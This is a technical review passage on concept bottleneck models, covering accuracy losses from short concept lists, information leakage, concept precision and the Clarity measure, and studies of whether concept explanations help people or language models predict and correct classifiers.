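With ten concepts, the hyperbolic model is more than twice as accurate as the label-free one. Without a limit, they are practically equal, so the new way of scoring concepts helps only when the list is short. A linear classifier on the same backbone reaches 65.4%. The hyperbolic model falls 30.8 points short of that with ten concepts and 7.3 points short without a limit.

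On SUN397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, the hyperbolic model reached 65.7% accuracy with 20 concepts. Uyterlinde and colleagues estimate that a label-free model built on CLIP needs about 70 concepts to match this, although CLIP had learned from 20 times as many images. On ImageNet, however, the CLIP model did better with 20 concepts, at 51.8%. The researchers also point out that a hierarchy is less useful for classifying birds, which differ in details such as a spotted wing.

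### Why the losses differ so much

The next table collects results on ImageNet.

| Model | Source of the concepts | Limit | Unrestricted | Restricted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiQPM | learned, unnamed, backbone retrained | 5 per class | 76.1% | 75.3% | 0.8 |
| Take 5 | learned, unnamed, backbone retrained | 5 per class | 76.1% | 72.8% | 3.3 |
| M-CBM | found in the backbone, then named | 5 contributing | 76.2% | 72.2% | 4.0 |
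| Label-free model | named in advance | about 30 per class | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4.1 |
| Label-free model | named in advance | 5 contributing | 76.2% | 62.2% | 14.0 |
| glm-saga only | existing features, unnamed | 5 per class | 76.1% | 58–62% | 14–18 |
| Hyperbolic model | named in advance | 10 per class | 65.4% | 34.6% | 30.8 |

Retraining the backbone makes a large difference to accuracy. CHiQPM, Take 5 and the plain glm-saga layer all use about five unnamed features per class, but only CHiQPM and Take 5 retrain the backbone so that those features adapt to the restriction.

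Among the models with named concepts, M-CBM benefits from finding its concepts in a backbone already trained to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The hyperbolic model's backbone learned from image captions, which rarely mention what distinguishes one terrier from another, and the model has no trained concept layer that could make up for this. These differences probably explain much of the accuracy gap between the two models, but nobody has tested them separately.

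The gap also depends on the classes. On a ResNet-50, Tapli and colleagues' model had a gap of 5.8 points on ImageNet100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, and 11.9 on the 365 scenes of Places365. Places365 has more classes, and scenes overlap more than objects do. But the number of classes alone is a poor guide, since *AnyBottle* needed far more concepts for seven kinds of skin lesion than for 102 kinds of flower.

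Graded scores also make a short list more informative. When *AnyBottle* reduced its concepts to present or absent, it needed 90 concepts instead of 34 for ten easily distinguished classes, and 335 instead of 166 for the flowers, with about the same accuracy. A person can check "present" more easily than "present to degree 0.7", so a longer yes-or-no list may sometimes take less work.

Results under different limits can't go into one ranking, because the order of the methods can depend on which count of concepts is limited. LM4CV, Yan and colleagues' method, clearly needs fewer concepts in total than LaBo on birds. But its final layer connects every class to every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts for all 200 species. Under that limit, Srivastava and colleagues measured an accuracy of 3.6% for LM4CV and 42.0% for LaBo.

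*AnyBottle*'s average gap of 0.4 points raises the same difficulty, because the method limits the concept vocabulary but lets each class use all of it. M-CBM uses 271 concepts for birds but only about five for each decision.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Some researchers see a basic conflict between accuracy and short or faithful explanations. Chen and colleagues describe a dilemma in which using every concept is too expensive and dropping some lowers accuracy. They also give a bound on the probability of error after a person has corrected the first *k* concepts:

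*P*(error) ≤ ½ [*H*(*Y*) − *I*(*Y*; *C*ₖ)] + √(ε/2).

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the class, *I*(*Y*; *C*ₖ) is the information the *k* concepts provide about it, and ε measures how much the corrected scores differ from those in training. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits. If the concepts provide 7 of them and ε is zero, an ideal classifier is wrong at most 32% of the time. More concepts can only lower this bound. But the bound is an upper limit on the error, so a high value doesn't mean a short list must do badly. Eight well-chosen concepts could provide more information than 50 overlapping ones.

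Panousis and Marcos argue that flexible models gain accuracy by departing from what their concepts mean, so a model can be accurate and sparse while using the wrong concepts. They propose judging models on a single measure that combines accuracy, sparsity and concept precision.

Saralajew and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this view. They trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had marked in each CUB photograph, and the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. They then trained models to predict the standard 112 concepts and tested how well a linear classifier could recognise the species from the concept scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when each score could draw on most of the image, but 43% when each score came from a patch 33 pixels wide. Also training the patch model to recognise species raised this to 55% but lowered its accuracy on the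 concepts from 90% to 71%.

None of these models limited the number of concepts, so the loss came from keeping the scores closer to visible evidence. The estimate of that loss may be too high, because the annotators made mistakes and a small patch can't show the shape of a whole bird. The result applies to CUB's attributes, which may be too few or too coarse to identify 200 species.

The opposing view is that the loss mostly reflects poor concepts. Tapli and colleagues compared several models for scoring the same kind of concept list, all with the same ResNet backbone. On ImageNet100, the bottleneck's accuracy ranged from 85.6% to 90.1%, compared with 91.3% for the linear classifier. Changing the scoring model therefore reduced the gap from 5.7 points to 1.2. In another test, training the final layer to imitate the linear classifier raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%. Irrelevant concepts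 lowered accuracy by about 25 points when the concept layer was nonlinear.

One proposed method checks a concept list before training. For each image, it takes the 100 highest-scoring concepts, converts their scores to shares that add up to 1 and computes the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and is at most 4.61. On ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for terms from Roman law. On birds, the figures were 4.31 and 4.49. The check can reject an absurd list, but the difference on birds is so small that it probably couldn't identify the better of two sensible lists of bird attributes.

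*AnyBottle* tests this more directly by comparing a dictionary of concepts learned from general photographs with the same dictionary after further training for the task. For flowers, the further training turned an accuracy loss of 1.9 points into a gain of 1.1 and reduced the number of concepts needed from 404 to 166. For skin lesions, it reduced the loss from 12.4 points to 2.2, but the number of concepts rose from 358 to 447. For dog breeds, it made little difference.

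Accuracy also depends on how the concepts are named and labelled. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an openly available model, M-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 56.8% with the same backbone and the same NCC of 5. InternVL3.5's concept names were more general and more alike, so merging left 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648.

De Santis and colleagues' main results also give a rough estimate of how much brevity itself lowers accuracy. The next table shows how many points each model loses at an NCC of 5, compared with its average over six budgets from 5 to 30.

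| Dataset | M-CBM | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Skin lesions | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 6.9 |

Both models lose accuracy on all three datasets, which supports the view that the conflict is real. But the label-free model loses two to 27 times as much as M-CBM, so most of its loss is avoidable with better concepts. Limiting the list of concepts accounts for only part of M-CBM's loss. On ImageNet, rebuilding the backbone's features from the dictionary kept about 97% of the original accuracy before concepts were named or the list was limited. That step alone would lose roughly 2.6 points.

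The accuracy of the longer lists comes only partly from the concepts' meanings, although these estimates assume it all does. De Santis and colleagues found that, on birds, M-CBM with ten or more contributing concepts was about as accurate when they replaced the concepts with random words. A model with a shorter list may therefore lose some accuracy that never depended on what its concepts mean.

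## Hidden and wrong information in short explanations

A short list of concepts can still give the wrong reasons for a prediction. The concept scores may contain information beyond what the concept names describe, or the model may mark a concept as active when it isn't in the photograph. Limiting the number of concepts helps with both problems but doesn't fully solve them.

### How a score can leak

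Suppose a model has to tell apart four equally common species, two with red bills and two without. A yes or no to "red bill" would narrow the choice to two species. But the concept layer produces a number, and if it usually gives the four species scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.05, the final layer can identify each of them from this score alone. The explanation would be "red bill", although bill colour can't separate the first species from the second.

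This extra information, called leakage, also makes corrections unreliable. A user who sees that the second species' bill really is red might raise the red-bill score from 0.80 to 1, and the model would then switch to the first species.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, *I*. Let *Cᵢ* be the true label for concept *i*, *Ĉᵢ* the model's score for it and *Y* the class:

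- Task leakage means that *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*), so the score reveals more about the class than the true label does. In the example, the true label provides one bit about the species and the score provides two, so one bit leaks.
- Inter-concept leakage means that *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Cⱼ*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Cⱼ*), so the score reveals more about another concept than the true label does. For example, the "red bill" score might also show whether the bird has red legs.

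This can happen without anyone intending it. Training rewards the final layer for predicting the class, so the layer uses any differences in the scores that help.

### Random concepts can be accurate

Srivastava and colleagues proved that even a meaningless concept layer can preserve most of what a backbone knows. Take a backbone with *d* features and replace the concept layer with *k* random combinations of them, using weights drawn from a normal distribution. Let *f*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b* be any class score that one could compute directly from the features *z*. The final layer tries to reproduce it from the *k* random scores, and the expected squared error of its best attempt satisfies

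*E*(*k*) ≤ λ(max) · (1 − *k*/*d*) · ‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and *E*(*k*) = 0 if *k* ≥ *d*.

Here λ(max) is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is their variance in the direction where they vary most, and ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

The proof is mostly geometric. The *k* random combinations span a *k*-dimensional space with a random orientation, and the final layer can reproduce the part of *w* that lies in it. On average, that part contains *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*. The rest is lost, and λ(max) limits how much error this can cause. Once *k* reaches *d*, nothing is lost, because the final layer can undo the random mixing.

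The backbone that Srivastava and colleagues used for birds has 512 features. If λ(max) is 2 and ‖*w*‖² is 3, the bound is 5.94 for five random concepts, 3 for 256 and 0 for 512. The bound is exact when the features vary equally in all directions. In that case, five random concepts capture about 1% of the variance in the class score, and 256 capture half.

The argument for limiting the number of concepts to curb leakage is that if each class may use only five, random concepts should be nearly useless, so a model that is still accurate must have meaningful ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with random concepts did fall quickly as Srivastava and colleagues lowered the NEC, the average number of concepts per class.

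However, the theorem assumes one fixed set of *k* concepts. With an NEC of 5, each class can use a different five concepts out of hundreds, which makes random concepts more useful. Real features also don't vary equally in all directions. If nearly all of their variation lies along 50 directions, about 50 random concepts can recover nearly all of it.

On birds, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy at an NEC of 5, compared with 76.7% for the unrestricted model. The backbone had already learned to classify these 200 species, so almost any combination of its features probably reveals something about the species. With a CLIP backbone, which had no such training, random concepts reached only 25.4%.

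### VLG-CBM and its gains

Srivastava and colleagues designed their own model, VLG-CBM, to make the concepts match what is visible in the image. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists visual features for each class.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, searches the training images of each class for that class's concepts and draws a box around each one it finds. The method discards boxes with a confidence below 0.15 and concepts that the detector never finds, which removes phrases such as "loud music".
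3. The concept layer learns to predict which concepts the detector found in each image. Some of the training images show only the contents of a box, so that the layer learns from the relevant part.
4. The glm-saga solver fits a sparse final layer.

The next table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5.

| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
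| Birds | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |

Across five datasets, VLG-CBM beat the earlier bottleneck models by 4.3 to 51.1 percentage points. Its explanations also looked more natural. For bird images, only 0.6% of the five largest contributions came from the absence of a concept, such as "not dark wingtips", compared with 23.1% for the label-free model. Online workers who compared the two models' explanations slightly preferred VLG-CBM's, with an average score of 3.33 on a 1-to-5 scale where 3 meant no preference.

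The first row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because random concepts also beat the label-free model by 15 points. Strangely, VLG-CBM hardly benefited from longer lists. Its accuracy on birds was 75.79% with five concepts per class and averaged 75.82% over six limits from 5 to 30.

### "Bird pizza"

De Santis and colleagues found the likely reason by replacing VLG-CBM's concepts with random dictionary words. They put "bird" before each word, as in "bird pizza", to make the detector more likely to find something. They didn't change the number of concepts, their assignment to classes, or the rest of the method.

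The model with random words was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted model at an NCC of about 1.5, meaning one or two concepts accounted for nearly all of a typical class score. The model with real concepts did about the same.

The leak comes from the second step of the method. Suppose the concept "bird pizza" is assigned to the northern cardinal. The detector searches for it only in photographs of cardinals, and every photograph of another species counts as not showing it. The concept layer therefore learns to recognise cardinals under the label "bird pizza", whatever the detector finds. If the concept were named "red crest", the same score would look like a sensible reason for the classification. A stricter limit on the number of concepts can't fix this, because one such concept is almost enough to identify the species.

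De Santis and colleagues then had the detector search for every concept in every photograph. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and shorter lists lowered accuracy again, as they do in other models. With few concepts, accuracy was only slightly higher for real concepts than for random words.

The new version also had trouble learning its concepts. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a photograph labelled as showing a concept scores higher than one without that label, so guessing gives 50%. Its concepts averaged 62% on birds, and the worst tenth averaged 46%. For M-CBM, the researchers' own model, the figures were 90% and 79%. But they compared each model with labels from its own labelling system, so a high AUC shows that the labels can be learned but doesn't show whether they are correct.

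M-CBM leaked too, and its real concepts clearly outperformed random words only when three to five concepts contributed. Even with short lists, models using random words were far more accurate than guessing, which would be right 0.5% of the time. A random phrase may lead the labelling system to pick out a visible pattern, such as round birds with reddish patches. The concept layer can learn this pattern even though the phrase doesn't describe it.

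### Concepts read from the wrong part of the bird

A score can also match the label while depending on the wrong evidence. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with their patch model, which computes each concept score from one small patch of the photograph. They checked whether the patch was near the body part that the concept describes.

For the model trained on species-wide labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. A distinctive head is enough to predict every species-wide label. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

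A short list could make this problem harder to notice. Five concepts about the wings, belly and tail look like five separate pieces of evidence, but if the model predicts them all from the bird's head, they may be closer to a single piece.

Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers and shows the user a single score computed from them. They blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. On average, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The explanation could therefore keep listing a concept whose evidence was no longer visible, while the prediction changed for reasons the explanation didn't show.

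The displayed scores also accounted for only part of this model's accuracy. With species-wide labels, the model identified 76.9% of the birds, while a linear classifier given only the displayed scores identified 69.7%. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%.

### Few concepts, most of them false

If annotators have labelled each image, researchers can check directly whether the active concepts are present. Panousis and Marcos call the share that are present concept precision, and they combine it with two other quantities in a measure called Clarity:

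Clarity = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*P* + 1/*A*).

*S* is sparsity, the average share of concepts that are inactive in an image. *P* is concept precision, and *A* is the accuracy of the model's predictions. The combined score is the harmonic mean of *S*, *P* and *A*, so it is low whenever one of them is low.

Two of their bird models show how it works. Both use the smaller of two CLIP backbones and choose concepts from CUB's 312 attributes. One takes its concept scores directly from CLIP and selects concepts with an L0 gate. The other gets its scores from a concept predictor trained on human labels and selects concepts with a Bernoulli gate.

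| Concept scores | Active concepts | *S* | *P* | *A* | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 51 | 0.838 | 0.148 | 0.766 | 0.32 |
| Trained predictor | 12 | 0.962 | 0.527 | 0.696 | 0.69 |

For the CLIP model, Clarity is 3 / (1.19 + 6.76 + 1.31) = 0.32. Most of the sum is the 6.76 term, which is large because the model's precision is low. The CLIP model is seven points more accurate than the model with the trained predictor, but only about seven or eight of its 51 active concepts are present in a typical photograph. For the model with the trained predictor, about six of 12 are present.

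A precision of 15% is hardly better than chance. When Panousis and Marcos switched on nearly all the concepts in another model, 10.6% of them were correct, roughly the same as for a random selection. CLIP's scores for these attributes had an AUC of only 0.54, compared with 0.88 for the trained predictor. The CLIP model therefore seems to identify birds using differences in scores and gates that have little to do with the concepts' names.

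Shortening the list doesn't repair this. In another test, Panousis and Marcos kept only a fixed number of the highest-scoring concepts for each photograph.

| Concepts kept | Precision, trained predictor | Accuracy | Precision, CLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.3% | 22.6% | 21.6% | 21.7% |
| 8 | 75.4% | 34.1% | 21.2% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 67.6% | 47.8% | 19.2% | 34.2% |
| 32 | 54.7% | 60.7% | 17.1% | 43.2% |
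| 64 | 38.3% | 70.8% | 14.1% | 50.6% |

Cutting the number of concepts from 64 to four doubles the precision with the trained predictor, but with CLIP, more than three quarters of the concepts are false even when only four remain.

The label-free model had a similar problem. With CUB's attributes, it had about 12 active concepts per photograph, 70.1% accuracy and 16.9% precision. On the same backbone, the trained predictor with a Bernoulli gate had a similarly short list but 53.8% precision. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label-free model, which was designed for a much longer list of concepts.

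Concept precision also depends on CUB's unreliable labels. A concept counts as false if the annotator overlooked it, so the true precision may be higher. But every model is scored against the same labels, so label errors probably don't explain differences as large as 15% versus 53%.

Clarity also barely changes with the length of the list. If the model with the trained predictor had 30 active concepts instead of 10, with the same precision and accuracy, its Clarity would fall only from 0.69 to 0.68, even though a reader would have three times as many concepts to check. With larger vocabularies, the sparsity term matters even less, so Clarity mainly measures precision and accuracy.

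### Do people trust explanations with correct concepts?

Panousis and Marcos tested whether Clarity matches people's trust in a model. They recruited 50 people online and gave each 30 lists of active concepts, with each concept's contribution to the prediction. Participants judged from each list whether the model had classified the bird correctly. They answered on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"), and a model's average answer was its trust score.

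The lists came from 100 photographs and eight models, which gives 800 combinations, so the correlations are based on only eight models. The last column of the table gives approximate 95% ranges for a sample of that size.

| Measure | Correlation with trust | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Concept precision | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | −0.13 to 0.92 |
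| Accuracy | −0.47 | −0.88 to 0.35 |

Trust clearly rose with precision, but eight models are too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone does, or that sparsity has no effect on trust.

The models also fall into two groups. Those with a trained predictor had an average trust score of 0.79 and an average Clarity of 0.56, while those based on CLIP averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any property that separates the two groups would correlate strongly with trust, whether or not people cared about it.

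To try to rule out the length of the list as an explanation, Panousis and Marcos ran a regression that predicted trust from Clarity and sparsity together. The standardised coefficient was 0.97 for Clarity and 0.001 for sparsity, so they concluded that sparsity has no separate influence on trust. They also report that the two predictors overlap too little to distort the estimates.

The regression can't support that conclusion, because Clarity includes sparsity. If sparsity rises while Clarity stays the same, precision or accuracy must fall. The coefficient for sparsity therefore combines the effect of a shorter list with the effect of worse concepts or predictions. A better experiment would vary the number of concepts while keeping their precision fixed.

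Their results also suggest that sparsity adds little to Clarity as a predictor of trust. When they removed sparsity from the formula, the correlation was still 0.97.

The trust score measures how often people believed a model was right, not how often they were correct about it. The CLIP model in the earlier table is more accurate than the model with the trained predictor, so people who trust a model because its concepts look right may trust the less accurate one.

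### Measuring leakage

Concept precision measures whether the active concepts are present, but not whether their scores contain extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced two measures of this extra information, both based on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more the model's concepts reveal about the class than the true concept labels do. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more the model's concepts reveal about one another than the true concept labels do.

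*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four kinds of model, each trained once on automatically discovered concepts.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM, which treats concepts as probability distributions | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information. Its low leakage scores therefore don't make it the most trustworthy model, because a model can score almost perfectly on leakage while its concepts play no part in the decision.

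*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead uses two tests based on the model's predictions. In the first, the researchers shuffle the concept labels among the images and retrain the model. Each image's set of labels stays together, so the concepts are as common as before and occur in the same combinations, but they are now unrelated to the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

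The other test uses a model trained on the correct labels and replaces its concept scores with the true values. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something besides those values. The label-free model leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage on either test.

### Reducing leakage or making use of it

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the final layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised information bottleneck, a limit on how much information can pass through. In the example with four species, rounding would make the two red-billed species indistinguishable, as they should be.

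Saralajew and colleagues measured how rounding concept scores affects bird recognition. After they trained an ordinary bottleneck model on separate labels for each photograph, a linear classifier recognised 57.2% of the birds from the original scores and 52.1% from the rounded ones. With species-wide labels, rounding made almost no difference (69.0% and 68.5%). Each species has its own combination of 112 labels, so yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it.

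Training the concept layer before the final layer prevents the class labels from directly shaping the concept scores. For a bird model trained this way, *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 72.1% accuracy with 16 concepts and 73.8% with 112. The paper calls this training order a "zero-leakage protocol", but that is too strong. VLG-CBM also trains its concept layer first, and the random concepts in Srivastava and colleagues' theorem are not trained at all.

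A small number of human labels can make automatically labelled concepts more accurate. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) compared concept scores with true labels and found a large gap between class accuracy and concept accuracy. On one dataset, VLG-CBM had an F1 score of 0.98 for classes but only 0.54 for concepts. The paper's own method, VH-CBM, adds human labels for all the concepts in a few hundred examples. With 340 randomly chosen examples, it was more accurate than models that used only automatic labels or only the same number of human labels.

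Other designs change how the model represents concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe some methods that first separate the image into independent factors, others that arrange concepts in decision trees, and others that treat concepts as probabilities. They compare ten designs and credit only four with addressing leakage.

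Some designs add a side channel, which gives the final layer additional information from the image. This makes the concept scores less likely to leak extra information, but the explanation leaves out whatever passes through the side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models often need such extra information because most lists of concepts are incomplete. For example, a model that can't distinguish scaly from smooth skin will have trouble recognising reptiles. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) partly agrees. It accepts controlled task leakage when the concepts are insufficient, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

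To test the argument, Espinosa Zarlenga reduced CUB's concepts to 22. A bottleneck model designed to avoid leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unnamed features reached 73.3%. The two models recognised the 22 concepts about equally well.

The larger model could simply have ignored its named concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training loss:

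*L*(int) = average of *L*(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*).

Here *g*(*x* | *C* := *c*) is the output of the concept layer after the true labels *c* have replaced its concept scores, *f* is the final layer, and *L* is the prediction error. The term rewards the model for predicting the correct class *y* once someone has corrected all the concepts, so the final layer has to learn to use the corrected concepts.

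With this term, the larger model shared an average of 4.3 of its five largest weights per class with the smaller one. Two training runs of the smaller model shared 4.5 with each other. Without the term, the larger model shared 2.0 with the smaller one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the larger model uses concepts in much the same way as the smaller one and that there is little reason to call it less interpretable.

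The two models' accuracies differ by almost 26 points, so the models must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs. Yet a short explanation listing the five concepts with the largest weights would look nearly the same for both. It would be less misleading if it also showed the total contribution of the 500 unnamed features, as the explanation of the topiary garden did with its 46% remainder.

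## Whether short explanations help people predict, check and correct a model

A concept explanation can succeed in four ways: people may like it, trust the model more because of it, use it to predict the model's output, or use it to catch the model's errors. Papers often don't distinguish between these, but a doctor may find an explanation clear, trust the model and therefore accept a wrong diagnosis. Experiments show that some concept explanations help people predict a model's output, and several studies found that people like them. The evidence on trust is mixed, and the evidence that people catch more errors is weak. Hardly any of these experiments varied the length of the explanation, apart from those by Ramaswamy and colleagues and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

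### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output for a given input. If *p*(*x*) is the person's guess and *f*(*x*) is the model's output, the score on *N* test inputs is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*p*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*)].

People can score well at predicting a model's answers without using the explanations. If a model classifies 90% of photographs correctly, someone who recognises every object and ignores the explanation will match the model 90% of the time. Experimenters therefore need a comparison group without explanations, and answers that people can't guess from the input alone. To make guessing harder, they can hide the class names or include many inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model gets half of the inputs wrong, a person who always names the correct class scores only 50%.

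The explanation can also reveal the answer. If the explanation for a news article shows that "football" counts strongly towards "sport", a reader can copy the answer. In a stricter test, readers first see explanations for some examples, then predict the model's answers on new ones without explanations.

### Five features from a sparse or a dense layer

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict a sparse final layer better than a dense one. Each task showed five features that the layer used for one ImageNet class, along with their weights and a computer-generated image that strongly activated each feature. Without being told the class name, people chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class.

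Over about 1,000 tasks per layer, they chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

People may still use prior knowledge when the class name is hidden. Someone who recognises feathers in the pictures may guess that the class is "quill" and look for a photograph of a quill. But in some tasks, the right photograph showed an object from a different class. People still chose correctly 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the dense one, so they seem to have learned something about the model beyond the name of the class.

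Both groups in the experiment saw five features, so it didn't compare short lists with long ones. The sparse layer used 39 features per class on average and the dense layer used 2,048, so five features are a much better sample of the sparse layer. The sparse layer's features may also have been easier to recognise. The scores come from a vote among up to five people, weighted by their confidence, so individuals may do worse. The network was trained to resist deliberately altered images, which makes the pictures of its features clearer.

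### Beer reviews and news articles

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 concepts without labels. During training, one language model summarises each concept from the passages that activate it most, and another marks the words in new texts that fit the summary. Training then brings the concept's activations closer to these marks, which favours concepts that are easy to describe.

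The researchers recruited 24 people and used 20 beer reviews and 20 articles from AG News, a collection with four topics. Participants first classified the texts without help. They then saw an explanation from one of four methods, predicted the model's output and rated their confidence, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Beer, correct | Beer, confidence | News, correct | News, confidence |
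|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Every method raised accuracy, but all of them also lowered confidence on the beer reviews. With three people per text, each score for an explanation is based on about 60 answers, so ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel on the beer reviews by only one answer.

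The gains over no explanation are larger, but the explanation described the same text for which people had to predict the classifier's output. It also showed how much each concept contributed to the classes, so people could partly read off the answer. They had seen the texts before, which may have helped. The results show that people can read these explanations, but not that they could predict the classifier's output on new texts. All four methods used 20 concepts, so the experiment doesn't test shorter lists.

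### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as stand-ins. Their test has three steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, the most important concepts for each class.
2. It usually also reads example texts with the classifier's answers. Some versions add the concepts behind each answer.
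3. It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without any explanation of them.

The researchers tried vocabularies of 3 to 500 concepts, and very large ones often worked best. They attribute this to showing the language model only the concepts whose importance passed a threshold. The result therefore supports using a large vocabulary while keeping each explanation short.

When the real class names were visible, explanations made no detectable difference. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, could classify the texts itself and seemed not to use the concepts. Explanations clearly helped once the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". They used these tests to rank methods for finding concepts. A method that splits the features into non-negative parts came first, and two older methods did worse than giving no explanation.

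Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, then found that language models can predict a classifier's answers without using the explanations. On several datasets, a simulator given only the task description and the class names still matched more than 70% of the classifier's answers. The classifier got half of the test texts wrong, so a simulator that always chose the correct class would match only 50%. To reach 70%, it must also reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The same ambiguous texts may mislead both the simulator and the classifier, so including many errors doesn't fully prevent the simulator from matching the classifier without the explanations.

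Adding explanations changed few predictions, even when their quality differed greatly. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's concept for "dentist" included "dentistry" and "teeth", while another method listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against "dentist", yet both scored 71.2%. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

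Hiding the class names creates another shortcut. The researchers showed this by using the class names themselves as concepts, so that the explanation of "Class_0" was "surgeon". These explanations contained no information about how the classifier works, but they scored higher than every real method.

Poché and colleagues repeated the *ConSim* test and got broadly the same ranking, but the ranking is now harder to interpret, because a method may rank highly because its concepts reveal the hidden class names rather than because they describe how the classifier decides. The new results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations altogether, since the researchers used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and stronger ones might behave differently. Neither paper tested its ranking of concept methods with people.

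### How correcting a concept works

To correct a bottleneck model, the user compares its concept scores with the input and replaces any that are wrong, and the final layer then computes the prediction again. With a linear final layer, the effect is easy to calculate. If the score of concept *k* changes by δ, the lead of class *r* over class *q* changes by

(*wᵣₖ* − *w_qk*) δ.

In the invented bird example, lowering "red bill" by 3 cut the lead of "tern" over "gull" by (1.5 − 0.5) × 3 = 3, just enough to put "gull" ahead.

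A short list makes correction easier because the user has fewer concepts to check, but it also gives the user fewer ways to fix a wrong prediction. For example, a birdwatcher who notices yellow legs can't use this observation if the model has no concept for them. If the prediction is wrong even though all the listed scores are right, the user has no score to correct.

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of correcting concepts by replacing the model's concept scores with stored labels. *Measuring What Matters* defines this benefit as the accuracy after correcting at most *b* concepts minus the accuracy before. The choice of concepts can matter more than their number. *TRACE* (2026) presents a model that uses brain scans to judge how tumours respond to treatment. Correcting about five of the most influential concepts gave most of the possible gain, but correcting more than two randomly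 chosen concepts made the model less accurate than making no corrections. Some of its concepts depend on others, as a percentage change depends on the measured sizes, so correcting one without the others can create a contradiction.

The model in *NeRD* (2026) diagnoses skin lesions from written statements about concepts. The researchers corrected an average of 2.26 concepts in each of 73 cases, which raised accuracy from 80.8% to 85.8% and fixed about a quarter of the wrong diagnoses. However, they chose only cases in which both the diagnosis and a concept were wrong, so no correction could make a correct diagnosis wrong.

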